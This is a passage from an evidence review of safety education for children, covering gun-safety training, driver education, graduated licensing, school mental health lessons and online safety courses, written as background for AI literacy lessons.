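American children learn that if they find a gun, they should leave the area without touching it and tell an adult. The best-known programme teaching this rule is the National Rifle Association's Eddie Eagle, which uses a cartoon eagle. Researchers can test whether children follow the rule by leaving a real but disabled gun where a child will find it and watching through a hidden camera.

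Himle and colleagues (2004) tested gun-safety training with 31 children aged 4 and 5. Some took the Eddie Eagle course, some took behavioural skills training, in which children rehearse the correct response and receive feedback, and some had no training. Both courses taught the children to recite the safety rule. Those who had rehearsed it were also better at acting it out when an adult asked them to. But neither course made the children reliably follow the rule when they found a gun and thought they were alone.

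Other studies found the same gap. Hardy (2002) observed pairs of 4- to 7-year-olds with access to a real pistol, and a week-long safety course made no significant difference to whether they played with it. Jackman and colleagues (2001) left boys aged 8 to 12 in a room with a handgun in a drawer, and more than 90% of the boys who handled it said they had received gun-safety instruction. We can't tell from this what the boys would have done without the instruction, but parents can't safely assume that a child who has had it will leave a gun alone.

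Rehearsal worked better with slightly older children. Gatheridge and colleagues (2004) repeated the comparison with 45 children aged 6 and 7. Almost all could recite the rule after either course, but those who had rehearsed it were more likely to follow it when they found a gun. Some children in both groups still failed this secret test. When one did, a trainer came in and had the child practise the right response with the gun still there. After that, most of these children began to follow the rule.

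This method, called in situ training, has the most consistent results of any gun-safety lesson for young children, but the studies are tiny. *Firearm injury and young children*, a 2025 review, lists one with five preschoolers and another with five children with intellectual disabilities. Training every child this way would also be expensive, because someone has to stage a convincing discovery of a gun for each child and watch what happens. In a study of 18 families, Novotny and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the cost by teaching parents online to do the training themselves.

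A much cheaper lesson has since worked surprisingly well. Kjærvik and Bushman (2023) randomly assigned 226 children aged 8 to 12 to watch a one-minute video about gun safety or car safety. In the gun video, a police chief in uniform explained the rule. A week later, the children came to a laboratory in pairs, watched part of a film and played in a room where the researchers had hidden two disabled handguns in a drawer. Nearly all the children found the guns.

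| What the children did | Gun-safety video | Car-safety video |
|---|---|---|
| Told an adult about the gun | 34% | 11% |
| Touched a gun | 39% | 67% |
| Pulled the trigger | 9% | 30% |
| Average time holding a gun | 9 seconds | 62 seconds |

This is good evidence that education can change what children do, not only what they say, because the study was randomised and the researchers observed the children's behaviour directly. The children were older than those in the earlier studies, which may explain why a video was enough. But the follow-up was only a week later, and children may behave differently in a university laboratory than in a friend's bedroom. Two in five of the children who saw the gun video still touched a gun, and about one in eleven pulled the trigger.

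Locking a gun in a cabinet protects a child without relying on the child to behave safely. Many American states have child-access prevention laws, under which adults may be prosecuted for leaving a gun where a child can reach it. Cummings and colleagues (1997) found that accidental shooting deaths of children under 15 were 23% lower than expected in the first 12 states to pass such laws. Webster and Starnes (2000) found a fall of 17% across 15 states, but almost all of it came from Florida, where deaths fell by 51%. The other 14 states together had no statistically significant reduction. Florida's law may have worked better because it allowed felony charges and was widely publicised, but something else that happened in the state could also explain the fall. RAND, a research organisation that reviews the evidence on American gun laws, places these laws in its highest evidence category for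 reducing firearm suicides and accidental shootings among young people.

Storage laws still depend on an adult locking the gun away every time, and free locks do not necessarily make that more likely. *Impact of cable lock distribution on firearm securement* reports a 2024 trial with families whose children had needed an emergency mental health assessment. Every family received advice about keeping guns locked up, and half also received free cable locks. The locks made no difference to whether families secured all their guns. More than 80% of each group said they did, which left little room for improvement, and many had probably heard the advice before.

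### School driver education

People sometimes compare AI lessons to driver education, which has had the largest randomised test of any lesson in this section. In the late 1970s, the US government paid for a trial with about 16,000 high-school pupils in DeKalb County, Georgia. Researchers randomly assigned them to a course of about 70 hours that experts had designed to be the best available, a much shorter course, or no driver education at school.

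Pupils from the long course had somewhat fewer crashes per driver in their first months on the road. But this advantage soon disappeared, and the group as a whole did not have fewer crashes. Lund, Williams and Zador (1986) reanalysed the results for every pupil assigned to each group, whether or not they had gone on to drive. Those assigned to the long course were more likely than the untaught pupils to get a licence and to have a crash.

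The two results are compatible because the number of crashes depends on how many pupils drive as well as on how well they drive:

crashes per pupil = share of pupils who drive × crashes per driver

As an invented example, suppose that 500 of 1,000 untaught 16-year-olds get a licence and 10% of them crash, which makes 50 crashes. If a course reduces the risk to 9% but leads 600 of 1,000 pupils to get a licence, there will be 54 crashes. A researcher who compared only the pupils with licences would conclude that the course had worked, even though more teenagers crashed.

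Roberts and Kwan's Cochrane review (2001) covers this trial and two others, from Australia and New Zealand. It found that driver education leads teenagers to get their licences earlier, and found no evidence that it reduces crashes. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a summary of reviews of road safety measures, records the result as no reduction in crashes and an increase in injuries because more teenagers were driving. It also lists a review of 24 randomised trials of courses for licensed drivers, which found no reduction in crashes either. These drivers already had licences, so earlier licensing cannot have offset a benefit from the courses.

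Connecticut stopped paying for driver education in 1976, and some school districts dropped it. Robertson (1980) estimated that about three quarters of the 16- and 17-year-olds who would otherwise have got a licence through a school course waited until they were at least 18. Crashes in that age group fell substantially. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, but the result is consistent with the DeKalb trial. Both suggest that driver education affects crashes by changing how much teenagers drive.

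An earlier licence also has benefits. A 16-year-old who can drive may be able to take a job or get to a better school, and her parents may be glad not to drive her there. Without the course, some of the extra crashes would still have happened later, when the pupils started driving. But schools had offered the course to make teenagers safer, and it failed to do so.

The courses in these trials are more than 40 years old, and newer ones may be better. Many now use simulators to train new drivers to notice hazards, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a planned randomised trial in Pennsylvania with 999 learners aged 16 and 17. A third will take professional lessons on the road, a third an online course in spotting hazards and a third an unrelated online safety course. The researchers will follow them for six months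 after they get their licences. States that require training already have lower crash rates among new drivers, but nobody has yet shown in a rigorous trial that the training is the reason.

### Graduated licensing

Graduated licensing deliberately limits new drivers' exposure to risk. A new driver first gets a learner's licence and may drive only with a fully licensed adult in the car. An intermediate licence then lets her drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers, because new drivers crash most in those conditions. She then gets a full licence. New Zealand introduced the first complete scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and most American states have since followed.

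*Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* pooled five studies and found that graduated licensing reduced road accidents by 19% (confidence interval 12% to 25%). The reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. Three of the studies were before-and-after comparisons. The reviewers classed the other two as randomised trials, which is surprising because graduated licensing normally applies to every new driver in a state.

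Queensland, Australia, tightened its licensing rules for new drivers shortly before the financial crisis of 2008. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* found that crashes among new drivers fell there, and that the limit on passengers at night seemed to be an important reason. Crashes at night and crashes with passengers both fell, as one would expect if the rule itself had worked. But the financial crisis may also have contributed, because teenagers drive less when they or their parents have less money. The results for fatal and serious crashes were weaker, and were not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of people with licences.

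*Promoting transportation safety in adolescence* describes graduated licensing as effective mainly because it delays licences and limits teenagers' opportunities to crash. There is some evidence that this postpones some crashes rather than preventing them. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared American states with strong graduated licensing and states with none. Sixteen-year-old drivers had 26% fewer fatal crashes under the strong rules, but 18-year-olds had 12% more. Across all drivers aged 16 to 19, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

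That is a serious objection to counting only the youngest drivers, as many evaluations do. One explanation is that 18-year-olds in states with strict rules have had less practice by that age. Another is that many states exempt people who wait until they are 18 to apply, so some teenagers wait and then start driving alone with no supervised practice. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) studied 136,643 people in Ohio. They found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to follow the graduated rules and take a training course, did better in the licence examination than applicants aged 18 to 24, who did not. This may simply be because the younger applicants came from families with more time and money for practice. New Jersey applies its restrictions to all new drivers under 21, so teenagers cannot avoid them by waiting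 until they are 18.

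## Mental health lessons for whole classes

Mental health lessons are a close comparison for AI lessons about loneliness, dependence and crisis, which are among the main worries about children and chatbots. The trials are also much newer than those of driver education, and several involve thousands of pupils. Depression has no physical safeguard like a pool fence, so researchers cannot compare these lessons with one, but they can measure the effect of the lessons alone.

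Most of these courses adapt a treatment used for people who are unwell. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches patients to question unhelpful thoughts and change how they respond to them. Mindfulness training teaches people to notice their thoughts and feelings without judging them. These courses teach the techniques to the whole class, including pupils with no symptoms.

### The MYRIAD trial

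*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of ten mindfulness lessons involving 8,376 pupils aged 11 to 14 in 84 UK schools. The researchers randomly assigned each school to teach the lessons or continue its usual teaching about emotions, relationships and health. A year later, the two groups differed by 0.005 standard deviations in depression, 0.02 in social, emotional and behavioural problems and 0.02 in wellbeing. The confidence intervals rule out a benefit larger than 0.07 on any of the three.

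Pupils attended nine of the ten lessons on average, and teachers covered 83% of the material. But *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Jones, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 70% and 90% of pupils practised outside lessons at most three times.

The lessons looked better in an economic analysis. They cost about £71 per pupil, and Kuyken and colleagues estimated an 83% probability that they were good value by the health service's usual standard. That estimate depends on a tiny difference in quality of life, which could easily be due to chance. When the researchers judged value by the three main outcomes instead, the probability fell below 40%.

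Pupils who had the lessons did slightly worse on 5 of 28 secondary outcomes. Right after the lessons, they reported more symptoms of panic and obsessive-compulsive disorder and weaker mindfulness skills. A year later, their teachers reported more emotional symptoms. The pupils also reported more hyperactivity and inattention in both surveys. The researchers made about 60 secondary comparisons across the two surveys, so they could expect about three significant differences by chance, roughly half of them favourable. They found six, all unfavourable. Chance could still explain this, because pupils who score badly on one of these scales tend to score badly on others.

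Jones and colleagues surveyed the pupils again after two years or more. The earlier harms had disappeared, and the lessons still had no effect on depression. In the larger of two groups of schools, pupils who had taken the lessons scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on wellbeing. But only 42% of that group took part in the follow-up, and the difference was not significant when the researchers left out pupils with missing answers instead of estimating those answers. Teachers in those schools also reported less stress and a better school atmosphere. The team, which includes many of the original researchers, concludes that the lessons as taught are not suitable for 11- to 14-year-olds.

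### An app, cartoons and role-play

In the *Future Proofing Study*, Werner-Seidler, Mackinnon and colleagues (2025) used an app instead of a teacher to teach CBT skills to 13- and 14-year-olds. The app, SPARX, is a fantasy game with seven 20-minute modules. The researchers randomly assigned 134 Australian schools, with 6,388 pupils, to SPARX or to no programme. Twelve months later, they found no difference between the groups in depression, anxiety, distress or insomnia. Depression had fallen slightly more in the SPARX group at six months, but only 31% of pupils answered that survey.

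In the SPARX group, 43% of pupils never finished a module of the app, and only 22% completed the four that the researchers thought necessary for prevention. One pupil commented, "I could be playing way better games." Schools were supposed to set aside class time for the four modules, but many told pupils to use the app in their own time.

SPARX did better in an earlier trial with 16- and 17-year-olds, where it reduced depression by 0.29 standard deviations. The researchers in that trial checked that schools had timetabled the sessions, and 59% of pupils completed the programme. The skills may therefore help older pupils who learn them. But a government that bought the app for every school should expect a result closer to that of the later trial.

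The most positive recent trial is of OurFutures Mental Health, which comes from the same university as the Australian vaping lessons. Each of its six lessons combines a 20-minute cartoon with a class activity. Grummitt, O'Dean and colleagues tested it on 784 pupils in ten schools (*Efficacy of a school-based, universal prevention programme for depression and anxiety*, 2025). Three months after the first survey, anxiety had fallen by 0.34 standard deviations more among taught pupils than among controls. Depression had fallen by 0.29 more, just short of statistical significance. Taught pupils knew more about mental health straight after the course, but the controls had largely caught up by three months, perhaps because most of their schools taught the subject too.

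An effect of 0.34 would be large for lessons of this kind, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Seven of the 17 schools withdrew after the researchers had assigned them to a group, six of them from the control group. This left the groups unbalanced, with boys making up 73% of the taught pupils but only 38% of the controls. Among pupils who answered each survey, the raw averages show anxiety falling less in the taught group (0.2 points) than in the control group (0.75 points). The researchers' statistical model, which allows for sex, age and pupils who dropped out, instead estimated an advantage of 1.05 points for the lessons. The model may be right, but the reported benefit depends heavily on its adjustments.

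England's government paid for a larger trial, called AWARE, with 12,166 pupils aged 13 and 14 in 153 schools. *School-based intervention study examining universal approaches for depressive symptoms* (Deighton, Hayes and colleagues) compared two courses with usual teaching. In Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM), outside instructors led five lessons based on role-play. In The Guide, teachers gave six lessons on mental disorders, stigma and where to find help. After three to six months, YAM had not reduced depression. The Guide had made pupils slightly more willing to seek help, by 0.10 standard deviations, but as the abstinence trials showed, intentions may not become actions.

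*Effectiveness of school mental health awareness interventions* (Deighton, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) reports some further short-term benefits. The Guide improved pupils' knowledge and attitudes, and YAM seemed to reduce emotional difficulties at first in schools that managed to deliver it. But 9 to 12 months after the lessons, pupils who took either course had more emotional difficulties than the controls. Those who took The Guide were also less satisfied with their lives. The briefing advises English secondary schools not to use either course until researchers understand why.

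WISE Teens, an Australian course, taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage strong emotions. In Harvey and colleagues' 2023 trial of this approach, pupils' relationships with their parents got worse. *Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions* (Foulkes, Guzman Holst and Andrews, 2025) lists the trial among several large ones that found a mixture of null and harmful effects.

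### How common harm is

In *Scoping review*, Guzman-Holst, Streckfuss Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful results in trials of CBT and mindfulness lessons. They found harmful results in 10 of 112 programmes. These results appeared in 5 of the 15 studies they rated as high quality, compared with 2 of the 75 weakest.

It is alarming that a third of the best studies found harm, but those five studies cover only four trials, because two of them report on MYRIAD. Counting every study that found at least one harm is also as generous a standard as counting at least one benefit was for comprehensive sex education. In one of the four trials, researchers measured 14 outcomes and found harm on part of one. However, small or careless studies would miss a small harm, so the figure for all 112 programmes is probably too low.

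These are some of the harms in the review, in standard deviations:

| Course | Pupils in the trial | Who did worse | What got worse | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, UK | 3,284 | Pupils eligible for free school meals | Depression and anxiety | 0.25 |
| CBT, Australia | 3,200 | Taught pupils on average | Emotional symptoms | 0.11 at 6 months, 0.06 at 12 |
| CBT, Germany | 646 | Taught pupils on average | Helpful behaviour towards others | 0.41 |
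| Mindfulness, Australia | 308 | Boys | Anxiety | 0.22 |
| Mindfulness, US | 251 | Taught pupils on average | Difficulty pursuing goals | 0.37 |
| CBT, US | 127 | Pupils with some depressive symptoms | Beliefs linked to depression | 0.50 |

The largest effects come from the smaller trials, where chance has more influence. The Australian CBT course was an earlier version of OurFutures Mental Health. Its developers rewrote it after this result, and Grummitt and colleagues found no sign of harm from the new version.

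It is not clear which pupils are most at risk. In MYRIAD, pupils already at high risk of mental health problems had depression scores a year later that were 1.47 points higher (about 0.12 standard deviations) than those of similar pupils in control schools. But in the Australian mindfulness trial, anxiety rose among pupils who started with low levels of depression.

### Why lessons might make pupils feel worse

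The most reassuring explanation is that the lessons taught pupils to recognise and report symptoms they already had. This is plausible for a course such as The Guide, which did improve pupils' knowledge. It fits MYRIAD less well, because teachers also reported more emotional symptoms in their pupils, though knowing which schools had the lessons may have influenced their reports. Foulkes and colleagues also point out that more accurate answers could just as easily be more positive.

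Another possible explanation is rumination, which means going over bad feelings repeatedly, alone or with a friend. Other research has found that rumination makes symptoms worse, and some pupils said in interviews that mindfulness exercises made them dwell on negative thoughts or cry. The interviews are evidence that some pupils had a bad time, but not that rumination caused the average differences in the trials.

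Lessons may also draw pupils' attention to a problem before they can do anything about it. The American CBT course in the table taught pupils to notice negative thoughts but left challenging them until the last few sessions. Its researcher suggested this as a reason for the harm. This is plausible, but the trial was small and the reviewers rated its risk of bias as high.

Foulkes and Andrews have proposed that awareness lessons teach some pupils to label ordinary distress as illness. *Early interventions for self-harm among children and young people* explains how this label could become self-fulfilling. A girl who is nervous before exams might decide she has an anxiety disorder, start to see herself as ill and avoid whatever makes her nervous, which makes her more anxious.

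The wider research programme that included AWARE provides some indirect support for this. It tested five courses in 513 English schools. According to the University of Manchester's *Landmark study reveals promising mental health interventions for schools*, the most promising course helped pupils see everyday emotions as normal. Schools Week reports that the other four had negative effects on some pupils. But the courses differed in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show that labelling was the problem.

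The classroom may also matter, because a pupil who feels low has to think about that feeling among classmates, some of whom seem to be coping better. Foulkes and colleagues say that these explanations still rest on theory and interviews. To test the role of rumination, for example, researchers would have to measure it during a trial and check whether it rose before symptoms did.

### Small effects across a population

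Many researchers still defend universal lessons. Hayes, Deniz and colleagues (2025), in *Universal, school-based, interventions to improve emotional outcomes in children and young people*, pooled 71 studies with 63,041 young people. After the lessons, anxiety was 0.09 standard deviations lower and depression 0.11 lower. They argue that an effect too small for one child to notice can still matter across a country. Venturo-Conerly, Osborn and colleagues (2023), in *RE: Do no harm*, add that most young people with a mental illness get no treatment, especially in poorer countries.

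The long-term effects are about as small. Andrews and Foulkes (2024), in *Debate*, cite an earlier review that found effects of *g* = 0.07 for depression and *g* = 0.09 for anxiety more than a year after universal lessons (*g* is read like *d*). They call these effects trivial and expect them to be even smaller when ordinary schools teach the lessons without researchers' help.

But "trivial" may be too harsh. Suppose that 20% of pupils who don't get the lessons have depressive symptoms above some worrying level. If scores follow a bell curve and the lessons improve everyone's by 0.07 standard deviations, the share falls to about 18.1%, or 19 fewer pupils in every 1,000. For anxiety, an effect of 0.09 would mean 24 fewer. In a year group of 600,000, the lessons would keep about 11,000 pupils below the worrying level for depression. At MYRIAD's cost per pupil, that comes to roughly £3,700 for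 each of them. A government might reasonably pay that, though most of them would be only slightly better off, since 0.07 standard deviations is less than half a point on the 27-point depression questionnaire in the SPARX trial.

The defenders' arithmetic is therefore sound, but it assumes a real effect of 0.07. The confidence intervals from the largest trials suggest that the effect is smaller, at least for these courses. The greatest reduction in depression compatible with the results was 0.05 for MYRIAD and about 0.06 for SPARX, both after a year, and 0.05 for YAM after three to six months. Hayes and colleagues rated only 9 of their 71 studies at low risk of bias, and found signs that studies with disappointing results for depression had gone unpublished.

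Small harms also add up across a population. If a course worsened symptoms by 0.11, as the early version of OurFutures did at six months, about 32 more pupils in every 1,000 would cross the same threshold.

Jones and colleagues still think that good evidence supports the wider group of lessons on emotions and relationships. They cite Bonell and colleagues (2026), who argue that the case for dropping universal programmes rests on weak evidence and poor reasoning. MYRIAD cannot settle that dispute, because its control schools were already teaching such lessons.

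Andrews and Foulkes would rather spend the money on pupils who want or need help. They point to BESST, a British trial in which teenagers signed up for a CBT workshop and their depression improved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with usual care. If 100 pupils in a school of 1,000 attended, the total benefit would be 100 × 0.17, or 17. A universal course with a real effect of 0.07 would achieve 1,000 × 0.07, or 70. The workshop would do more good in total only if the universal effect were below 0.017. In MYRIAD, the estimated effect was a worsening of depression by 0.005.

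Some programmes change the school as well as teaching lessons. Foulkes and colleagues describe one in Bihar, India, in which lay counsellors worked to improve the atmosphere of whole schools. Depressive symptoms and bullying fell substantially, and the benefits lasted for two years. However, *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Whole-school Interventions* (Balasooriya Lekamge, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found smaller benefits across 28 trials, mostly in rich countries, of programmes that combined lessons with changes to the school and work with parents or the community. These programmes cut the odds of being bullied online by 25% but had no significant effect on anxiety or depression.

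## Online safety lessons

American schools began teaching children how to stay safe online in the early 2000s, often with help from the police. These lessons are the closest precedent for AI literacy lessons, because both try to make children careful users of a technology that keeps changing.

One of the first courses was i-SAFE, which a non-profit foundation ran partly with federal money. It used FBI guidelines, and police led one of its five parts, according to THE Journal's *Campaign Promotes Safe, Responsible Internet Use for Students* (2002). At first, every class from fifth to eighth grade had the same slide lectures on online citizenship, personal safety, computer viruses, plagiarism and the law. By 2010, 45% of young American internet users said they had been taught internet safety at school.

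The courses gave much the same advice. *A Content Analysis of Youth Internet Safety Programs* (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2014) examined 33 lessons from i-SAFE and three other well-known programmes. The most common messages were to tell an adult about anything upsetting and not to share personal information. Many lessons told children never to meet anyone they had got to know online, and those for older pupils often told them not to bully. Other lessons covered privacy settings and passwords. *Youth Internet Safety Education* (Finkelhor, Walsh and colleagues, 2020) reports that lessons on sexting, which means sending sexual messages or pictures, warned that a picture could spread, make the sender lose a job or college place, or lead to prosecution.

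### The i-SAFE study

Chibnall, Wallace and colleagues (2006), in *I-SAFE Evaluation*, studied 2,099 pupils from fifth to eighth grade in Kentucky, Nebraska and Oklahoma. Twelve schools taught the I-SAFE course and six served as a comparison. The researchers did not assign the schools at random. They considered, among other factors, whether the principal wanted to teach the course that year. Pupils answered the same survey six times over nine months.

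The pupils who took the course scored higher on all seven measures of knowledge, and the gains lasted until the end of the study. Their behaviour was mostly no different from the comparison group's. The table shows how much each group had improved by the third survey, in standard deviations, as calculated in *Interventions for Children, Youth, and Parents to Prevent and Reduce Cyber Abuse* (Mishna, Cook and colleagues, 2009). Negative numbers mean that pupils got worse.

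| Outcome | Took the course | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of internet safety | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Knowledge of computer viruses | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Recognising online predators | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Avoiding inappropriate behaviour online | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Keeping personal details out of email and screen names | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Talking to others about internet safety | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The course had a large effect on knowledge of internet safety but almost none on inappropriate behaviour. One of its aims was to encourage pupils to talk to others about safety, but pupils in the comparison group improved more at this than those who took the course.

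Chibnall and colleagues point out that few pupils were taking risks to begin with, so there was little behaviour to improve. This is a fair defence of the course, since a study of this size could easily miss a small fall in behaviour that was already rare. The result does not prove the lessons were useless, but it gives schools no reason to rely on them.

Teachers also felt rushed in 72% of the lessons, and about half of the classes finished the whole course within a week. More teaching time was associated with greater knowledge on four of the seven measures, so a slower course might have taught pupils more, though it is less clear that it would have changed their behaviour.

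The study tested lessons in schools that probably already had web filters, because a law passed in 2000 required schools with federal funding to restrict pupils' access to harmful material. It therefore could not show whether lessons would protect children who had no filters. Mishna and colleagues summarise research in which filters reduced but did not eliminate children's exposure to sexual content, and also blocked harmless pages.

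Mishna and colleagues reviewed the field for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social programmes. Only three studies met their standards, and none had assigned pupils at random. One was the i-SAFE study. Another tested *Missing*, a Canadian computer game in which children play a police officer searching for a teenager whom an online predator has lured from home. About three weeks later, children who had played the game had cut back on emailing strangers by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for those who had not. The third study tested an anti-bullying course in a single school and was far too small to support any conclusion.

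A British study of 1,369 children aged 9 to 16 may help explain why knowledge had so little effect. Chibnall and colleagues report that the children knew the safety rules but did not clearly understand when or how to apply them.

### Be Internet Awesome

Google offers schools a free course called Be Internet Awesome, for children aged about 8 to 12. Its five lessons cover sharing information, spotting fakes, protecting passwords, being kind and asking for help, and four of them come with an online game. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire tested the course in the 2018–19 school year. They describe their study as the first rigorous evaluation of such a course.

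Researchers randomly assigned 18 elementary schools either to teach the course or to wait until the study ended. Two schools then withdrew, and errors in pupils' identification numbers ruled out two more. The results cover 1,072 fourth- to sixth-grade pupils in the other 14 schools. These pupils answered a survey before the lessons and another 6 to 12 weeks afterward.

Pupils who had the lessons were more likely to know what "catfishing" (pretending to be someone else online) and "digital footprint" meant, with odds ratios of 1.99 and 2.09. If half of the pupils without the lessons could define catfishing, about two thirds of those with the lessons would be able to. Pupils who had the lessons were also more confident that they knew what to do if someone was mean to them online or they saw something upsetting.

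The taught pupils felt surer of themselves, but they did not ask their parents for help more often, and they were no more careful about privacy and not measurably kinder, so it is not clear that the lessons made them safer. Their odds of harassing someone online were almost twice those of untaught pupils (odds ratio 1.96), although chance could explain the difference.

The trial might have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one. Pupils who got the lessons were more likely to own a phone and use social media from the start, which gave them more opportunities to get into trouble. At least two of the schools that were supposed to start later taught their own internet safety lessons. Many of the children were too young to have a social media account, so the researchers could test privacy habits on only part of the sample.

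### Recognising fakes

Children who use chatbots need to recognise false information, and some internet safety courses have tried to teach a version of this skill. In the Be Internet Awesome trial, the odds of identifying the signs of a safe website were about twice as high for pupils who had taken the course as for those who had not. The trial tested this with a multiple-choice question, so the result does not show whether a child would notice a fake website while browsing, or leave it after noticing.

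The *Missing* game was meant to make children warier of people who lie about themselves online. Players came to think it more likely that someone online would pretend to be someone else, by 0.13 standard deviations, but the increase was larger among children who had not played, at 0.29. The game may have done better at making the danger feel personal, since players' belief that someone might try to lure them away from home rose by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 among the other children.

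The i-SAFE pupils kept their advantage in recognising predators for nine months, the longest follow-up of the three. Here too, researchers asked pupils what they believed about deceptive strangers, but did not test whether they would reply to a message from one. Gun-safety researchers did test behaviour, by leaving a disabled pistol for children to find.

### What the lessons left out

Jones and her colleagues at the University of New Hampshire think that most internet safety lessons ignored what was known about prevention. *Evaluation of Internet Child Safety Materials Used by ICAC Task Forces* (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2012) reviewed 31 meta-analyses of lessons about drugs, sex, violence and other problems. Successful courses tended to have a structured plan and to teach skills with a known link to the problem. They gave pupils time for discussion and role-play, spread the teaching over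 several lessons and added homework or refresher sessions.

The team checked 16 internet safety lessons for these features. Only one included role-play, and no programme spent enough sessions on a single subject. The team also surveyed 91 law enforcement officers who gave internet safety talks. In their most recent talk, 86% had covered everything in one session and 7% had used role-play.

Talks like these still exist. D.A.R.E., which once taught drug refusal over 17 weeks, offers a single 45-minute lesson on online and social media safety for middle- and high-school pupils. According to its *Curricula & Lessons for Multiple Ages and Needs*, the lesson covers drug sales, bullying, exploitation, violence, mental health, identity protection, fraud and manipulation. If an officer gave these eight subjects equal time, each would get less than six minutes.

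Some of the standard advice also rests on doubtful reasoning. Jones and colleagues cite research in which children who shared personal information online were not at greater risk, and many ordinary online activities require sharing it. They also argue that most children who keep quiet about a problem already know they could tell an adult. These children may be embarrassed, afraid of getting into trouble or doubtful that telling will help. Reminding them to tell an adult does not remove these obstacles, but practising the conversation might.

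Telling an adult sometimes works. THE Journal reports that after the i-SAFE pilot in Utah, a pupil reported suspicious behaviour by their own teacher, which led to the teacher's removal. That is a serious benefit, but one case cannot show how often the lessons produce it.

Finkelhor and colleagues argue that lessons also gave a misleading picture of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse her. They usually warned of a stranger who lied about who he was. But in American police cases, most victims were at least 12, and more than two thirds of the adults arrested for online sex crimes against real children already knew the child offline. The adults relied less on lies than on flattery, attention and the promise of romance. A 14-year-old who has been talking to a man for weeks no longer thinks of him as a stranger, so a rule about strangers is unlikely to stop her.

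Arrest figures may exaggerate this pattern, because the police can probably identify a family friend more easily than an anonymous stranger. Some courses had improved by the time Jones and colleagues examined them. None still showed an older man preying on small children, and the stories usually involved teenagers who knew they were talking to an adult. But no lesson explained that sexual assault by someone the child knows is much more common than assault by a stranger from the internet.

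Frightening lessons may also make a problem seem normal by making it seem common. Jones and colleagues raise this concern about the sexting lessons, none of which told pupils that most young people do not sext. Researchers suspected the same effect in the federal advertisements against marijuana. Finkelhor and colleagues found that nobody had evaluated the warnings about prosecution.

Better teaching methods may not be enough to change behaviour. Be Internet Awesome included role-play and group discussion, but pupils behaved much as before. Its five lessons covered five different subjects, so it met only some of the critics' standards. A course that met all of them might do better, but that prediction is based on other fields.

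### Adding online risks to older courses

Finkelhor and colleagues propose that schools teach most online risks as part of courses on bullying, relationships and sexual abuse, instead of in separate internet lessons. (Facebook and the World Health Organization funded their work.) They point out that the online and offline versions of these problems often involve the same people. In one study, two thirds of online harassment episodes were connected to something offline. The offline versions also tend to be more common. For example, 36% of young people reported face-to-face bullying, while 15% reported cyberbullying. Above all, the older courses have much better evidence behind them.

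The evidence is strongest for bullying. Finkelhor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which school programmes reduced cyberbullying by 10% to 15% and the number of victims by 15%. Most of the programmes dealt with bullying in general, so the result is weak evidence of what a separate cyberbullying lesson would achieve.

KiVa, a Finnish programme, is one of the best-known anti-bullying programmes. It teaches pupils who witness bullying to support the victim, on the theory that bullies want status and lose interest when onlookers object. The first trial involved more than 8,000 children aged 9 to 12 in 78 schools. *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* gives the odds ratios as 0.68 for being a victim and 0.82 for bullying others. If 20% of children in schools without KiVa were victims, about 15% would be in schools with it. The programme also reduced cyberbullying.

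KiVa combines lessons with a set procedure that staff follow when bullying occurs, so some of its benefit may come from what the staff do. The lessons mainly try to change how students who witness bullying respond, so a victim can benefit without having learned anything. That makes KiVa a more promising model for sexual deepfakes than lessons that teach children to protect themselves, although the trial did not test it against them.

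Short lessons on preventing sexual abuse can change how children behave as well as what they know, at least when researchers test them. Cochrane's review covers 24 studies of courses, some only one 45-minute session long. *Effective Components of School-Based Prevention Programs for Child Abuse* gives the effects as 0.61 for knowing the facts, 0.45 for applying them and 0.96, which is very large, for protective behaviour. The reviewers found no sign that the lessons made children more anxious.

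It is much less certain whether these lessons prevent abuse. In a retrospective study, young women who had not taken such a course as children were about twice as likely to have experienced sexual abuse as those who had taken one. But the researchers did not assign anyone to the courses, and the schools that offered them may have differed in other ways. Reviewers also disagree about whether the lessons lead more children to report abuse. Finkelhor and colleagues say they do, while *Effective Components* reports no effect.

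The other courses on the list have weaker records. Programmes against abuse in teenage relationships have improved knowledge and attitudes, but Finkelhor and colleagues say that researchers have yet to show any effect on the abuse itself. Courses on excessive internet use, which are most common in East Asia, had mixed results across 13 studies. Some of the more successful ones took a broad mental health approach and focused on young people at high risk. Programmes that prevent suicide and self-harm in high-risk groups tend to be intensive and involve families, and Finkelhor and colleagues doubt that a general digital literacy course can offer that kind of help.

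The proposal is therefore well supported for bullying, plausible for sexual abuse and mostly unsupported for the other dangers. It is also largely untested, and a course that works against one danger might work less well after a school adds several more.

Finkelhor and colleagues make an exception for fraud, hacking and identity theft. Children need particular skills to avoid these, such as creating a secure password or recognising a scam, which have no obvious place in the offline courses. Separate technology lessons may be the best way to teach them, but researchers have evaluated very few such lessons.

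## AI literacy lessons and warnings

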